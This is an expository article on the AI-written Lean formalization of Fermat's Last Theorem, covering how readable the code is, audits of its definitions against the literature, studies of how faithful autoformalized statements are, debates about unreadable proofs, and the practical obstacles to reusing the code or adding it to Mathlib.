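| Definitions | Yes, for someone who knows the subject and looks up every name. Some differ from the textbook definitions. |
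| Intermediate statements | One at a time. Several are narrower than their names suggest. |
| Proof bodies | Barely. |

In its own assessment, which Anthropic published with its timeline, Claude lists "Not readable as mathematics" first among the weaknesses. Claude also quotes a statement in the project's internal documentation that the tree "has not been refereed as mathematics".

Reading the final statement can take far more work in other projects. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, the team and an author of the original paper had to read every definition behind the main theorem, down to Lean's basic terms, to make sure the statement had no extra assumptions or weakened conclusion.

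### Aids for readers

Anthropic removed the agents' comments from the files before release, so readers have to look elsewhere for explanations. `PROOF-PATH.md` is the best place to start, followed by the written walk-through and the HTML pages.

For Prove2Me, the agents wrote descriptions and proof explanations of the theorems with cards, but not of the local lemmas. Anthropic doesn't say whether the HTML pages include these descriptions and explanations, so it is worth opening a few pages to check before working through the raw code.

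A description can also repeat a mistake, since the agent that misunderstood a statement may have described it too. Prove2Me's public missions avoid this by having another agent translate the Lean code back. Chen and colleagues give an example for a statement related to a problem of Paul Erdős. It concerns the whole numbers from n + 1 to M, whose product is M!/n!. If some of them have the product n!, the others have the product M!/(n!)². In Lean, the statement is that a set with the first product exists exactly when one with the second does. In its translation, the agent pointed out that the two sets don't have to be complementary and that the statement also covers n = 0. Anyone with an AI agent can do the same for a statement in the Fermat code. The agent should get the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the theorem's usual name or the paper it comes from.

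### Comparing the code with the papers

Asher used AI agents differently, in two passes. For each selected part of a paper, one agent compared the paper's statements and constructions with the Lean code and reported what matched and what didn't. A second agent then checked the report against both the paper and the code, challenging apparent mismatches and looking for code the first had missed. The published comparisons include the corrections from the second pass. Each gives the result's number and page in the paper and links to the code in revision `aa2d8b3`, so a reader can check it without trusting the agents.

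The audit found that the code follows the broad strategy in Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's exposition. Some statements match the papers closely. Others are special cases, often restricted to Frey curves, or put a construction behind an abstract interface. In a few cases, Asher couldn't establish how the Lean version and the published one are related. None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error in the papers or the code.

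Asher chose which parts to compare, so the audit doesn't show what share of the 29,511 statements match the literature. The audit is also better evidence for what the code contains than for what it lacks, because an agent may miss a theorem in 60,000 files that have no comments and use machine-made names.

Two of the audited definitions show what kind of differences there are.

### What "modular" means in the code

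The conclusion of Wiles's main argument is that a curve is modular. In the code, this property is called `WeierstrassCurve.IsModular`, and its definition is in `Definitions/Def_FLTPrelim_Modularity.lean`. Most of the content is in a preliminary definition:

| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def IsModularModelOfLevel` | The name of the definition. |
| `(W : WeierstrassCurve ℤ) (N : ℕ)` | W is a cubic equation with integer coefficients, and N is the level. |
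| `∃ f : CuspForm (CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma0 N) 2,` | There is a cusp form f of weight 2 and level N |
| `f.IsNormalizedEigenform ∧` | that starts with 1·q and that the Hecke operators, a standard family of averaging operations, only multiply by constants, |
| `∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → W.IsGoodPrimeFor p → ¬ p ∣ N →` | such that, for every prime p that is good for W and doesn't divide N, |
| `ModularFormClass.qCoeff f p = (W.apOfModel p : ℂ)` | the coefficient of qᵖ in f equals a_p(W). |

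Here a_p(W) is p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo p, including the point at infinity. A prime p is good if the curve doesn't degenerate modulo p. The equation W is modular if all this holds for some N greater than 0. An integral model of a curve E with rational coefficients is an equation for the same curve with integer coefficients, and E is modular if one of its integral models is.

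It helps to try the definition on an example. The curve y² + y = x³ − x² goes with a cusp form of level 11,

q(1 − q)²(1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q²²)² ⋯ = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ − ⋯

Counting points by hand gives:

| p | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points modulo p | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| a_p = p + 1 − points | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Coefficient of qᵖ | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The numbers agree for every prime except possibly 11, which the definition skips, so the curve is modular.

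Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define modularity geometrically, by three equivalent properties. One is that there is a non-constant map, defined over the rational numbers, from the modular curve X₀(N) to E. N must be the conductor of E, a number built from the primes at which E degenerates. The other two properties relate E to a geometric object constructed from a modular form.

Matching coefficients imply that such a map exists, but the proof uses a deep theorem that Gerd Faltings proved in 1983. Asher's agents didn't find a theorem in the code that connects the two descriptions, so a reader who needs the map can't assume that `IsModular` provides it.

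A smaller difference is that the Lean definition allows any positive level, where the textbook uses the conductor. Another is that it ignores the primes that are bad for the chosen equation, even those that would be good for a better equation of the same curve. Claude is referring to this second difference when it writes that modularity in its code is a property of "a chosen equation".

N must be greater than 0. Otherwise N could be 0, and the condition on the coefficients would apply to no primes, because every prime divides 0. In Mathlib, `WeierstrassCurve` means any equation of the right form, including ones whose curve has a sharp point or crosses itself and so isn't an elliptic curve. Such an equation has discriminant 0. If a good prime is one that doesn't divide the discriminant, as is usual, the equation has no good primes and would trivially count as modular. This doesn't affect the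 proof, because the Frey curve's discriminant isn't 0.

To check such a point, a reader has to look up the names inside the definition:

```
git grep -nE 'def .*(IsGoodPrimeFor|apOfModel|IsIntegralModelOf)' -- '*.lean'
```

### A definition for curves that don't exist

Level lowering works with the Frey curve's mod p representation instead of the curve itself. The code therefore has a second notion of modularity, `FreyPackage.ModularRepOfLevel`:

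| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(P : FreyPackage) (N : ℕ)` | P is a Frey package, a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem in the tidied form that the proof starts from. N is the level. |
| `∃ (f : CuspForm … 2)` | There are a cusp form f of weight 2 and level N, |
| `(W : WeierstrassCurve ℤ)` | an equation W with integer coefficients |
| `(𝔪 : Ideal (integralClosure ℤ ℂ)),` | and an ideal 𝔪 in the ring of algebraic integers, |
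| `f.IsNormalizedEigenform ∧ W.IsIntegralModelOf P.freyCurve ∧` | where f is an eigenform as before, W is an equation for the Frey curve of P, |
| `𝔪.IsMaximal ∧ (P.p : …) ∈ 𝔪 ∧` | and 𝔪 is maximal and contains the exponent p, |
| `∀ ℓ : ℕ, ℓ.Prime → … → ℓ ≠ P.p →` | such that, for every prime ℓ other than p that is good for W and doesn't divide N, |
| `∃ a : …, … ∧ a - … ∈ 𝔪` | the coefficient of q^ℓ in f is an algebraic integer, and its difference from a_ℓ(W) lies in 𝔪. |

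The last line is a version of "equal modulo p". It needs the ideal because the coefficients of f don't have to be whole numbers. For example, a cusp form of level 23 has the coefficient (−1 + √5)/2, which is a root of x² + x − 1. Modulo 11, this polynomial has the roots 3 and 7. The choice of a maximal ideal containing 11 determines which of these roots the coefficient reduces to.

In the exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, the corresponding property is that the curve's representation is the same as one from an eigenform. Lean's version compares only numbers. Each a_ℓ is the trace of one of the representation's matrices, the sum of its two diagonal entries. For an odd prime p, enough of these traces determine a two-dimensional irreducible representation. Claude goes through the argument for this in its notes from the seventh day, while planning the proof of a related statement. Asher's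 audit didn't establish that the code contains the argument for this definition.

Fermat's Last Theorem implies that there are no Frey packages, so in hindsight any statement that begins "for every Frey package" is vacuously true. This doesn't make the proof circular, because the proofs of these statements can't use the final theorem. But because `ModularRepOfLevel` is restricted to Frey packages, a reader can't test it on an example, as one can with `IsModular`, and a project about other curves can't apply it.

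### Why the final theorem is still sound

A definition such as `IsModular` is used in both the conclusion of one theorem, which says that the Frey curve is modular, and the hypotheses of a later theorem. A weaker definition would make the first theorem easier to prove and the second harder, and a stronger one would do the opposite. The kernel has checked both proofs, so the agents did prove that the curve satisfies the definition, and the definition is strong enough for the rest of the argument.

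The final statement uses none of these definitions. One could rename `IsModular` to any unused word throughout the code and still have a valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The definitions can still mislead a reader who searches the code for a famous theorem. Someone who finds a theorem with "modular" in its conclusion might report that Claude formalized the modularity of semistable elliptic curves, the family that Wiles's theorem covers. That would be true only if "modular" is taken to mean matching coefficients, and only for curves that satisfy the Lean theorem's assumptions. According to the project's internal documentation, none of its versions of Ribet's, Wiles's, Mazur's and the Langlands–Tunnell theorems "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

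### Truth and faithfulness

Agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, mainly to see whether it was true as written. On the last evening, about an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that Claude had already approved. The lemma concerned abelian schemes, which are geometric objects whose points can be added. It assumed that two maps were isomorphisms of shapes but not that they respected addition. Shifting every point by a fixed amount is such an isomorphism, and it makes the lemma false. Claude rechecked its argument, agreed and decided to post a correction.

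This kind of review catches false statements, but it doesn't catch true statements with misleading names, which can still be used correctly in the proof.

The agents didn't always know which published argument they had formalized either. On the sixth day, about five hours after they had finished Mazur's theorem, a human reviewer's remark prompted Claude to reread the statements in the finished proof and find out which of Mazur's arguments it had followed.

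Two papers were candidates for the irreducibility argument. Mazur's 1977 paper determines which finite orders a rational point on an elliptic curve can have. A 1978 paper determines the primes p for which an elliptic curve can have a rational subgroup of order p, which is closer to what irreducibility requires. The 1978 argument relies on a "formal immersion", a map that keeps nearby points apart even at an infinitesimal scale. According to Claude, people usually cite the 1978 paper for the Frey curve, but Claude found no formal immersion in the finished proof. Because the Frey curve is semistable, a reducible representation leads to a rational point of order p on the curve or on a quotient of it, and the 1977 argument with two cusps then gives the contradiction.

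"So [the reviewer] is right," Claude concluded. A mathematician comparing the code with the 1978 paper would not have found the paper's key step in the code. But Claude could reconstruct the route from the statements alone, so a reader with enough patience and knowledge of Mazur's work can follow them.

### How often AI-written statements are faithful

Nobody has measured the share of faithful statements in the Fermat code. Studies of other formal statements give very different rates.

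Chen and colleagues cite a figure of about 43% to explain why Prove2Me needs human audits. The figure comes from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 378 school competition problems. A second small model, with 7 billion parameters, translated up to four of the answers per problem into Lean statements, and a program searched for proofs. The program proved 314 statements in all, including at least one for 28% of the problems.

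An automatic check sorted these statements into groups:

| Group | Share | Faithful in the manual audit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculations | 40.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Other true statements, such as "a number with this property exists" | 33.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Trivial statements of the form X = X | 22.9% | none |
| Apparently false calculations | 2.5% | mistakes by the automatic check |

One person audited 45 examples, and weighting the results by the size of each group gives the 43%. In one, the answer to the problem was 129, and the Lean statement was that there is a number greater than 125 that equals 129, which is true but leaves out the problem.

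The estimate is rough. If a third of the statements in the second group were faithful, the overall rate would be about 54%, and six unfaithful ones in a row would still turn up about one time in eleven. Bourigault and colleagues call the audit diagnostic and don't claim their results apply to other kinds of problems or to stronger systems.

Newer models do better. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements and counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two language models from different companies approved it. The test's results matched the majority view of human judges in 91.5% of cases, and it mostly erred by rejecting faithful translations. An AI agent with access to Lean produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the whole test. GPT-5.2, judging alone, accepted 83% of GPT-6 Astra's translations,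 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 21% of its own.

People make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 Lean statements that people wrote and reviewed before AI models audited them. The models found mistakes in 11. In another 7, the Lean code matched the published theorem, but the theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The released dataset contains the corrected statements. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 open problems and other statements in Lean, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

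At the other extreme, *M2F* (2026) describes a system that formalizes textbooks. A human expert compared the original text with every theorem statement the system then had to prove, and found no statement that needed changing.

| Statements | Written by | Faithful | Judged by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School problems, proved | 7-billion-parameter model | about 43% | one person | Bourigault and colleagues |
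| University level | AI agent | 57.7% | two language models | *Beyond Compilation* |
| University level | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% each | one language model | *Beyond Compilation* |
| *Annals* theorems | people | 78% before correction | AI models, then people | *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* |
| Textbook theorems | AI system | 100% | human expert | *M2F* |

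The 43% is a poor guide to the Fermat code because the statements it describes came from a much weaker model and each stood alone. In the Fermat proof, a statement has to help prove the one above it, so a true but irrelevant statement like the one about 129 would not help. The more likely failure is the kind Asher found, in which a statement does what the proof needs but is narrower than the theorem it is named after. None of these studies measures that kind of failure separately.

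### What a proof body looks like

The proof file that Chen and colleagues print as their example gives an idea of the format. It comes from the sensitivity project, not from the Fermat code. It is useful here because it proves the lemma about the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which takes only a few lines in ordinary mathematics, and because it still has its comments. It begins like this, after the statement:

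| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `-- Bridge 'eigenvalues₀ ⟨0, _⟩' to 'eigenvalues j'` | A comment that explains the next two lines. |
| `set i0 : Fin (Fintype.card V) := ⟨0, Fintype.card_pos⟩` | Let i0 be position 0 in the list of eigenvalues. |
| `set j : V := (Fintype.equivOfCardEq …) i0 with hj_def` | Let j be the vertex that corresponds to position 0. |

The ordinary proof starts with "let λ be the largest eigenvalue" and has none of these lines. The Lean proof needs them because it must first translate between Mathlib's two ways of labeling eigenvalues. `eigenvalues₀` numbers them from the largest down, and the lemma's statement uses this numbering. `eigenvalues` labels them with the rows of the matrix, here the vertices, and Mathlib's results about eigenvectors use these labels.

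A comment at the top of the file describes the proof as a standard "max-coordinate" argument. A mathematician can probably reconstruct the rest from that without looking at the code. The Fermat files have no such comments, so a reader would have to work out from `i0` and `j` that the lines are only bookkeeping. The names of the helper results don't explain much either.

To see proofs from the Fermat code that nobody has picked for their looks, a reader can draw some at random:

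```
git ls-files '*.lean' | shuf -n 20 | xargs wc -l
```

This lists 20 random files with their lengths. Many of the shortest will contain only a statement, so a file of a few hundred lines is a fairer example of a proof.

### Does it matter that the proofs are hard to read?

Several essays from the autumn of 2026 argue about unreadable proofs. Most are about AI mathematics in general, and some of their arguments don't apply to Fermat's Last Theorem, which already had a readable proof.

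In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that mathematics is about understanding and that answers without it are of limited use, even to people outside mathematics. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the work that a quick solution leaves for later. According to Cohn, AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often messy, poorly motivated and very unpleasant to read. People's work can start out that way too, but they try not to leave it like that. Cohn concludes that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all".

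Mathematicians did most of this explaining for Fermat's Last Theorem decades ago. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's exposition is far better than the code for learning the argument. Cohn's complaint applies more to the parts where the agents found their own route or changed a definition, because the literature doesn't cover those parts.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that a proof no person can read "fails to function as a proof at all" and that a computer's approval transmits a single bit of information. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that a proof becomes convincing through a social process in which people read, criticise, simplify and reuse it. In the 2026 paper they are criticising OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematics papers in October, not the Fermat proof.

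They ask who checks the definitions, who checks the checker and what use an unreadable proof is. Their example for definitions is Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, where the result is 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside, where it is 4. Mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids it covers. The final statement of the Fermat proof rests on no new definitions, so this objection has less force here than against a theorem that rests on thousands of lines of them. They attribute nanoda's failure in the summer to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but the postmortem from Lean's developers describes two unrelated bugs.

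Their question about usefulness is harder to answer. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), which appeared shortly before the Fermat release, defends the 1979 argument on this point. According to the paper, the argument was that readers make mathematics trustworthy, not that mechanical checking fails. But number theorists had read, taught and used Wiles's proof for 30 years before Claude started, so the theorem had already been through the social process. The Lean code adds a different kind of evidence.

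The main reply is that certainty is valuable even without understanding. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, mentions the Fermat proof only in passing, as part of a history of how mathematicians accept proofs. Fukui writes that a journal referee judges whether a proof is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and who deserves credit. A kernel fully settles the first question and part of the second. The rest is left to people, including what Fukui calls an "understanding debt", which matters because a method can be applied to the next problem only if someone understands it.

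Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, also describes how he believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. Writing the argument in Lean forced him to state one step as a separate claim, and he realised that his 60 pages didn't prove it. He had confused an expression that isn't a square as a formula with one whose value is never a square. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

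Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives similar reasons for formalizing mathematics in general. Lee also points out that people who formalize a proof by hand often understand it better and sometimes find a simpler argument. No person did that work in the Fermat run, so this benefit was largely lost.

The most modest of these arguments are about the Fermat proof itself. Buzzard told Anthropic that the techniques behind the proof could find errors in published mathematics and reduce referees' work. Anthropic writes that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation that people can understand. Since hardly anyone doubted the theorem, the proof is more valuable as a demonstration of what the method can do than as further evidence that the theorem is true.

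An unreadable proof can also be made more readable. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, as 17.4 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. It was longer than the Fermat proof, and no readable version existed at the time. According to Fukui, outside checkers confirmed it within about a day. Five days after the release, a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the original length, and the first guides for human readers followed. The Fermat proof would probably shrink less, because it has to include a lot of older mathematics that Mathlib lacks, but even a version a tenth as long would be much easier to study.

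## Reusing a result in another project

Using one theorem from the Fermat code in another Lean project takes five steps, and some mistakes produce no error message.

| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Find the theorem | The search misses it or turns up a namesake | Often not at all |
| Check that it is general enough | It covers only the case the Fermat proof needs | Lean asks for an assumption that the user can't prove |
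| Import it | It brings thousands of other files with it | The build runs out of memory or hits a system limit |
| Match the versions | The two projects use different versions of Lean or Mathlib | Lean rejects compiled files, or proofs stop working |
| Connect the definitions | The theorem is about a different object with the same name | A "type mismatch" error, or nothing |

### Finding a theorem and checking its scope

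A text search finds a theorem only if the user guesses a word in its name. Prove2Me's own search would suit this better, because it covers the descriptions in ordinary language, but Anthropic doesn't say whether outsiders can search the cards from the Fermat run. Once there is a candidate, three lines print its full statement and its axioms:

```lean
import Theorems.Thm_NAME
#check @NAME
#print axioms NAME
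```

The user then has to compare the statement with what they need, even when the theorem is famous. On the first day, the agents proved the Frobenius density theorem, which wouldn't be enough for a project that needs Chebotarev's stronger density theorem. Frobenius's theorem describes how often a polynomial factors in a given way modulo a prime. For example, the polynomial x⁵ − 1 factors in one way for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5 (a quarter of all primes), in another for remainder 4 (a quarter), and in a third for remainders 2 and 3 (half). The theorem doesn't give separate frequencies for remainders 2 and 3, because x⁵ − 1 factors into pieces of the same degrees in both cases. Chebotarev's theorem does, although Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions would also do in this small example.

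A theorem can also look more general than it is. In its notes from the seventh day, Claude discusses card c3d5e163, which compares the mod p representation of a curve W with a cusp form f of level N. As Claude describes them, the card's hypotheses are that p isn't 2, that the representation is irreducible, and that the coefficient of q^ℓ in f is congruent to ℓⁱ · a_ℓ(W) for nearly every prime ℓ. The conclusion is that the representation is unramified at every prime that doesn't divide pN.

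The exponent i can be any number, but Claude noticed that the determinants on the two sides match only if p − 1 divides 2i. For p = 7 and i from 0 to 5, only i = 0 and i = 3 satisfy this. For the other four values, the theorem is true only because its assumptions never hold. Someone who wanted to use it with i = 1 would import it without trouble and then fail to prove the congruence.

### General theory and special cases

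Buzzard writes on Xena that the code develops Fontaine theory, but only "enough of Mazur's work on the Eisenstein ideal" to deal with Frey curves. This suggests that some of the code is general and some is specific to this proof. The table sorts the main parts by how useful they are likely to be elsewhere.

| Part | Subject | Likely use in another project |
|---|---|---|
| Fontaine theory | Describes certain finite group schemes by linear algebra | Other modularity lifting theorems |
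| Modular curves and their Jacobians | The geometry behind modular forms | Rational points, maps to elliptic curves |
| Frobenius density | How often primes of each kind occur | Any argument that needs auxiliary primes |
| Automorphic results behind Langlands–Tunnell | Spaces of functions on groups of matrices | Other theorems about automorphic forms |
| Langlands–Tunnell | Mod 3 representations | Other elliptic curves, if the statement allows them |
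| R = T | The "minimal" case, where the representations ramify no more than they must | Similar lifting problems, but not the general one |
| Mazur's irreducibility theorem | The Frey curve | Almost none |
| Ribet's level lowering | The Frey curve, down to level 2 | Almost none |

The table goes by subject, so a user still has to check each statement. One example from the automorphic part shows what a general result looks like. In its notes from the fifth day, Claude relies on an argument by Roger Godement, with card d4bc5da4 as its last step. Let V be a space of functions on a region D of finite volume, and suppose that every φ in V satisfies

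max |φ| ≤ C · ‖φ‖,

where ‖φ‖² is the integral of |φ|² over D and C is the same for all φ. Then the dimension of V is at most C² · vol(D).

To prove this, take orthonormal functions φ₁, …, φₙ in V, fix a point x, and let s be the sum of the |φᵢ(x)|². Multiplying each φᵢ by the complex conjugate of φᵢ(x) and adding the results gives a function in V with value s at x and norm √s. So s ≤ C√s, which gives s ≤ C². Integrating over D gives n ≤ C² · vol(D).

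This argument does not involve Fermat's Last Theorem, elliptic curves or any other number theory. For example, it applies to linear combinations of the functions e^(2πikx) on the interval from 0 to 1, where k is an integer from −m to m. In this case C² is 2m + 1, which equals the dimension of the space. Claude needed the bound to show that a space of automorphic forms is finite-dimensional. Before importing the card, a user should check whether the Lean version allows any D and V or only the ones from that application.

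The Frey curve results are at the other extreme. Their statements are about Frey packages, which don't exist, so they are vacuously true and a user with a different curve can't apply them. Lean can confirm the first point in one line:

```lean
example (noPackage : FreyPackage → False)
    (P : FreyPackage) (N : ℕ) : P.ModularRepOfLevel N :=
  (noPackage P).elim
```

The assumption `noPackage` follows from Fermat's Last Theorem. The level N can be any number, so the conclusion of level lowering needs no further proof once the final theorem is available.

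The special theorem may rest on more general results. On the eighth day, an agent proposed testing the level-switching step of Ribet's argument on a quaternion algebra with class number 2, connected with the prime 11. Such a test would be hard to run on a statement about Frey packages, so this step was probably more general. Someone who needs level lowering for another curve could therefore follow the imports down from the special theorem until the statements no longer mention the Frey package. They may find a good part of the proof of Ribet's theorem there, though not the theorem itself.

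### Importing it

A project can use a downloaded copy of the code by adding these lines to its `lakefile.toml`, with the package name from the Fermat repository's own build settings:

```
[[require]]
name = "PACKAGE"
path = "../fermats-last-theorem"
```

Lean then compiles only the files that the imported theorem needs. The number depends on where the theorem sits in the dependency graph. To find out, build the one theorem in a fresh copy of the repository and count the compiled files:

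```
lake build Theorems.Thm_NAME
find .lake/build -name '*.olean' | wc -l
```

Reusing a basic lemma might require only a handful of files, but a theorem near the top of the dependency graph could require most of the repository. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) describes the full build as a job for a 96-core machine with more than 150 gigabytes of memory. Running comparator on the result takes another 15 hours on a single core and up to 300 gigabytes of memory.

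Asher also reports that some early users couldn't build the code, even on big rented machines, until they raised the system limit on memory mappings. The number of files is probably the reason. Lean maps each compiled file it imports into memory, and the traditional Linux limit is 65,530 mappings per program. By Ullrich's count, the Fermat code has 60,475 files and Mathlib has 8,312, a total of 68,787. A file that imports nearly all of them would exceed the limit, however much memory the machine has. The command `sysctl vm.max_map_count` prints the current limit.

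Names can also clash. The Fermat code includes files adapted from the Imperial project, so a project that imports both may define the same name twice, in which case Lean can't load them together. A milder clash delayed Claude on the ninth day, when a file failed with "Ambiguous term" errors. Mathlib uses the name `Gamma` for both a group of matrices and a function of complex numbers, and the file had opened both namespaces. Writing the group's full name, `CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma`, fixes this.

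The user can instead copy the theorem and the files it needs into the new project. This avoids depending on the whole repository, but the user must then maintain the copies.

### Matching the versions

A Lean project can use only one version of Mathlib at a time, so the Fermat code and the new project have to use the same one. Compiled files need an exact match. For example, some problems in Lean's benchmark LeanEval import an AI-written library called Tau Ceti, and according to the benchmark's instructions, downloading that library's compiled files works only with exactly the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. A script checks that the versions match. Without such a check, the first sign of a mismatch is usually an error about an incompatible file. Recompiling removes the error, but proofs can then fail because Mathlib has renamed or changed something they use.

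Prove2Me has the same restriction. According to Chen and colleagues, it offers several environments, each with fixed versions and fully isolated from the others.

The Fermat code moved to Lean 4.33 in August. By 21 September, when Ilin timed a build of the current Mathlib, Mathlib was using a release candidate of Lean 4.35. A user has to either keep their own project on the older version or update the Fermat files. Staying on the older version is fine for a single paper but awkward for a project that has to keep up with Mathlib. When the agents upgraded the code in August, they had to repair 19% of the proof files individually. At that rate, a theorem that depends on 1,000 proof files would need repairs to about 190 of them.

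### From matching coefficients to a map

The last step is to connect the code's definitions with the user's. This takes only a few lines for the final theorem, but connecting the definitions for modularity requires a serious theorem.

Suppose the number theorist wants a non-constant map from a modular curve X₀(N) to a given elliptic curve E. Such maps are useful because they turn special points on X₀(N) into points on E. The number theorist would first need to check whether the code's modularity theorem covers E. Asher's outline of the proof lists the modularity of semistable curves as a step, which suggests that there is a version for more than Frey curves. If the theorem requires a Frey package as input, the number theorist can't use it to get the map.

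If the theorem does cover E, it provides `E.IsModular`, meaning a cusp form whose coefficients match the point counts of E. The missing theorem is then:

*If E is an elliptic curve and `E.IsModular` holds, there is a non-constant map from X₀(N) to E, defined over the rational numbers, for some N.*

Asher's audit didn't find this in the code. A proof could go as follows.

| Step | What the code offers |
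|---|---|
| Replace the cusp form by a newform g, one that doesn't come from a lower level | The definition promises only an eigenform, so this may be missing |
| Construct an elliptic curve A from g, as a quotient of the Jacobian of a modular curve | Jacobians and Hecke algebras |
| Show that the point counts of A match the coefficients of g | The Eichler–Shimura congruence |
| Show that A and E, which have the same point counts, are isogenous | Tate curves, but apparently not the theorem |
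| Combine the maps from the modular curve to its Jacobian, then to A, then to E | Mazur's argument already sends points into the Jacobian |

Two elliptic curves are isogenous if there is a non-constant map between them that respects addition. The fourth step is the hardest and usually relies on Faltings's theorem. For semistable curves, an older theorem by Jean-Pierre Serre is enough. It applies to curves whose j-invariant isn't an integer. This includes every semistable curve over the rationals, because such a curve has at least one bad prime, which divides the denominator of its j-invariant. Serre's proof uses Tate curves, which the agents built for other reasons, so it is probably the best starting point for someone who wants the map.

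Level 11 shows why coefficients alone aren't enough. X₀(11) is itself an elliptic curve, with the equation y² + y = x³ − x² − 10x − 20. Modulo 2, 3, 5 and 7, it has as many points as y² + y = x³ − x², the curve used earlier to try out `IsModular`. A map of degree 5 goes from the first curve to the second, but nobody could work out its formula from the point counts. For a single curve like this, one could write out the formula and let Lean check it, without any isogeny theorem. One would still have to prove that the code's abstract X₀(11) has the first equation.

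The existing code would save a great deal of work. None of the five steps needs R = T, the 3–5 switch or Langlands–Tunnell, because those are all used to prove `E.IsModular`. The user would still have to prove classical results from before Wiles, but would already have some of the tools for doing so.

The gap is easy to miss because the import works. The gap appears only when someone tries to use the map and finds a cusp form instead.

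### Building on the code, inside and outside

When Anthropic announced the proof, it quoted Buzzard as saying that such AI-written formalizations are "robust enough to be built upon", since "the proof is multi-layered". This was clearly true during the run, when agents built thousands of theorems on definitions and statements that other agents had written, and the kernel accepted the result. If the lower layers had been badly wrong, the upper ones would not have fitted.

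But the agents had advantages that an outsider lacks. They all used the same versions and definitions, could search the descriptions, and could post a more general theorem when an existing one was too narrow. Even so, about 40% of the statements in the proof files are repeats. Asher thinks that building on the code from outside would be difficult, because the next project "cannot simply reuse" prerequisites that cover only special cases. This is compatible with Buzzard's judgement if Buzzard was talking about layers within one project.

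*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* tests the difference more directly. It is a case study of an AI-assisted formalization of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result about the cohomology of sheaves. The first version compiled without a `sorry`, but an expert reviewer found serious problems in the definitions, the generality of the theorems and the organisation of the files. AI agents then revised it and the expert reviewed it again. The agents had dealt well with local problems that a machine can check, but they remained weak at choosing definitions and designing the basic results that other people would use. The Fermat code is a different project by a different system, but an outside user would depend most on its definitions and basic results.

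Easy reuse would save a lot of work. Asher gives the example of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A formalization that assumed two results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, took about 33,000 lines, while the complete one took 1.2 million. Importing those results would therefore have made the complete version more than 97% shorter.

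So far, no other project has been reported to use a theorem from the Fermat code. Anthropic, Buzzard and Asher don't mention one. DAPLab counts 186 open missions on Prove2Me, including some in number theory and arithmetic geometry, but doesn't describe any as building on the Fermat theorems. Unannounced uses may exist. A project that imports the code normally lists it in `lake-manifest.json`, so searching those files in public repositories for the package name would reveal such imports. The search would miss copied code. The number of forks is weak evidence of reuse, since people also fork a repository just to read or build it.

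More is known about which other repositories people reuse. Lean runs LeanEval, a public benchmark of hard formalization problems, most of which already have a proof on paper. Comparator checks the submitted solutions. Ilin describes an audit that searched these solutions for declarations matching code in public repositories. More solutions had matches with Lean Pool than with any other repository.

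This ranking is weak evidence about the Fermat code. Ilin retrieved the analysis on 12 September, eight days after the release. The audit counts solutions that contain matching code, including copies, but leaves out ordinary imports, so it would not have counted a project that used the Fermat code as a package. Lean Pool, which Ilin runs, also has an advantage over a single proof because it covers over 200 projects in many fields.

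Ilin lists five more cases in which someone reused a result from Lean Pool. Two are in the maintainer's own projects and one is inside the archive. Of the other two, one copies the code with credit and one imports Lean Pool as a package. That is a small number for an archive meant to make reuse easy. The reused results include a fact about spanning trees in finite graphs, an isoperimetric inequality and a version of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. These results can be used outside the project they came from. In the Fermat code, that is more true of Godement's bound or the Frobenius density theorem than of anything about Frey curves.

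## What it would take to enter Mathlib

In its account of the run, Anthropic writes that the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". Mathlib's reviewers judge how well new code fits the rest of the library and how much work it will be to maintain, and these are the obstacles rather than correctness. The code has no `sorry` or extra axiom, either of which Mathlib's automatic checks would reject.

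### The standards

The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* says there is no formal description of what belongs in Mathlib. It says people who want to add a new theory should consider whether mathematics departments teach or study it, and whether it interests the maintainers, who would have to keep the code working. Most of the Fermat code passes this test easily, but it does worse on most of the other tests for inclusion.

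| What reviewers look for | How the Fermat code stands |
|---|---|
| Code that compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms | Passes |
| General statements | Many cover only what this proof needs |
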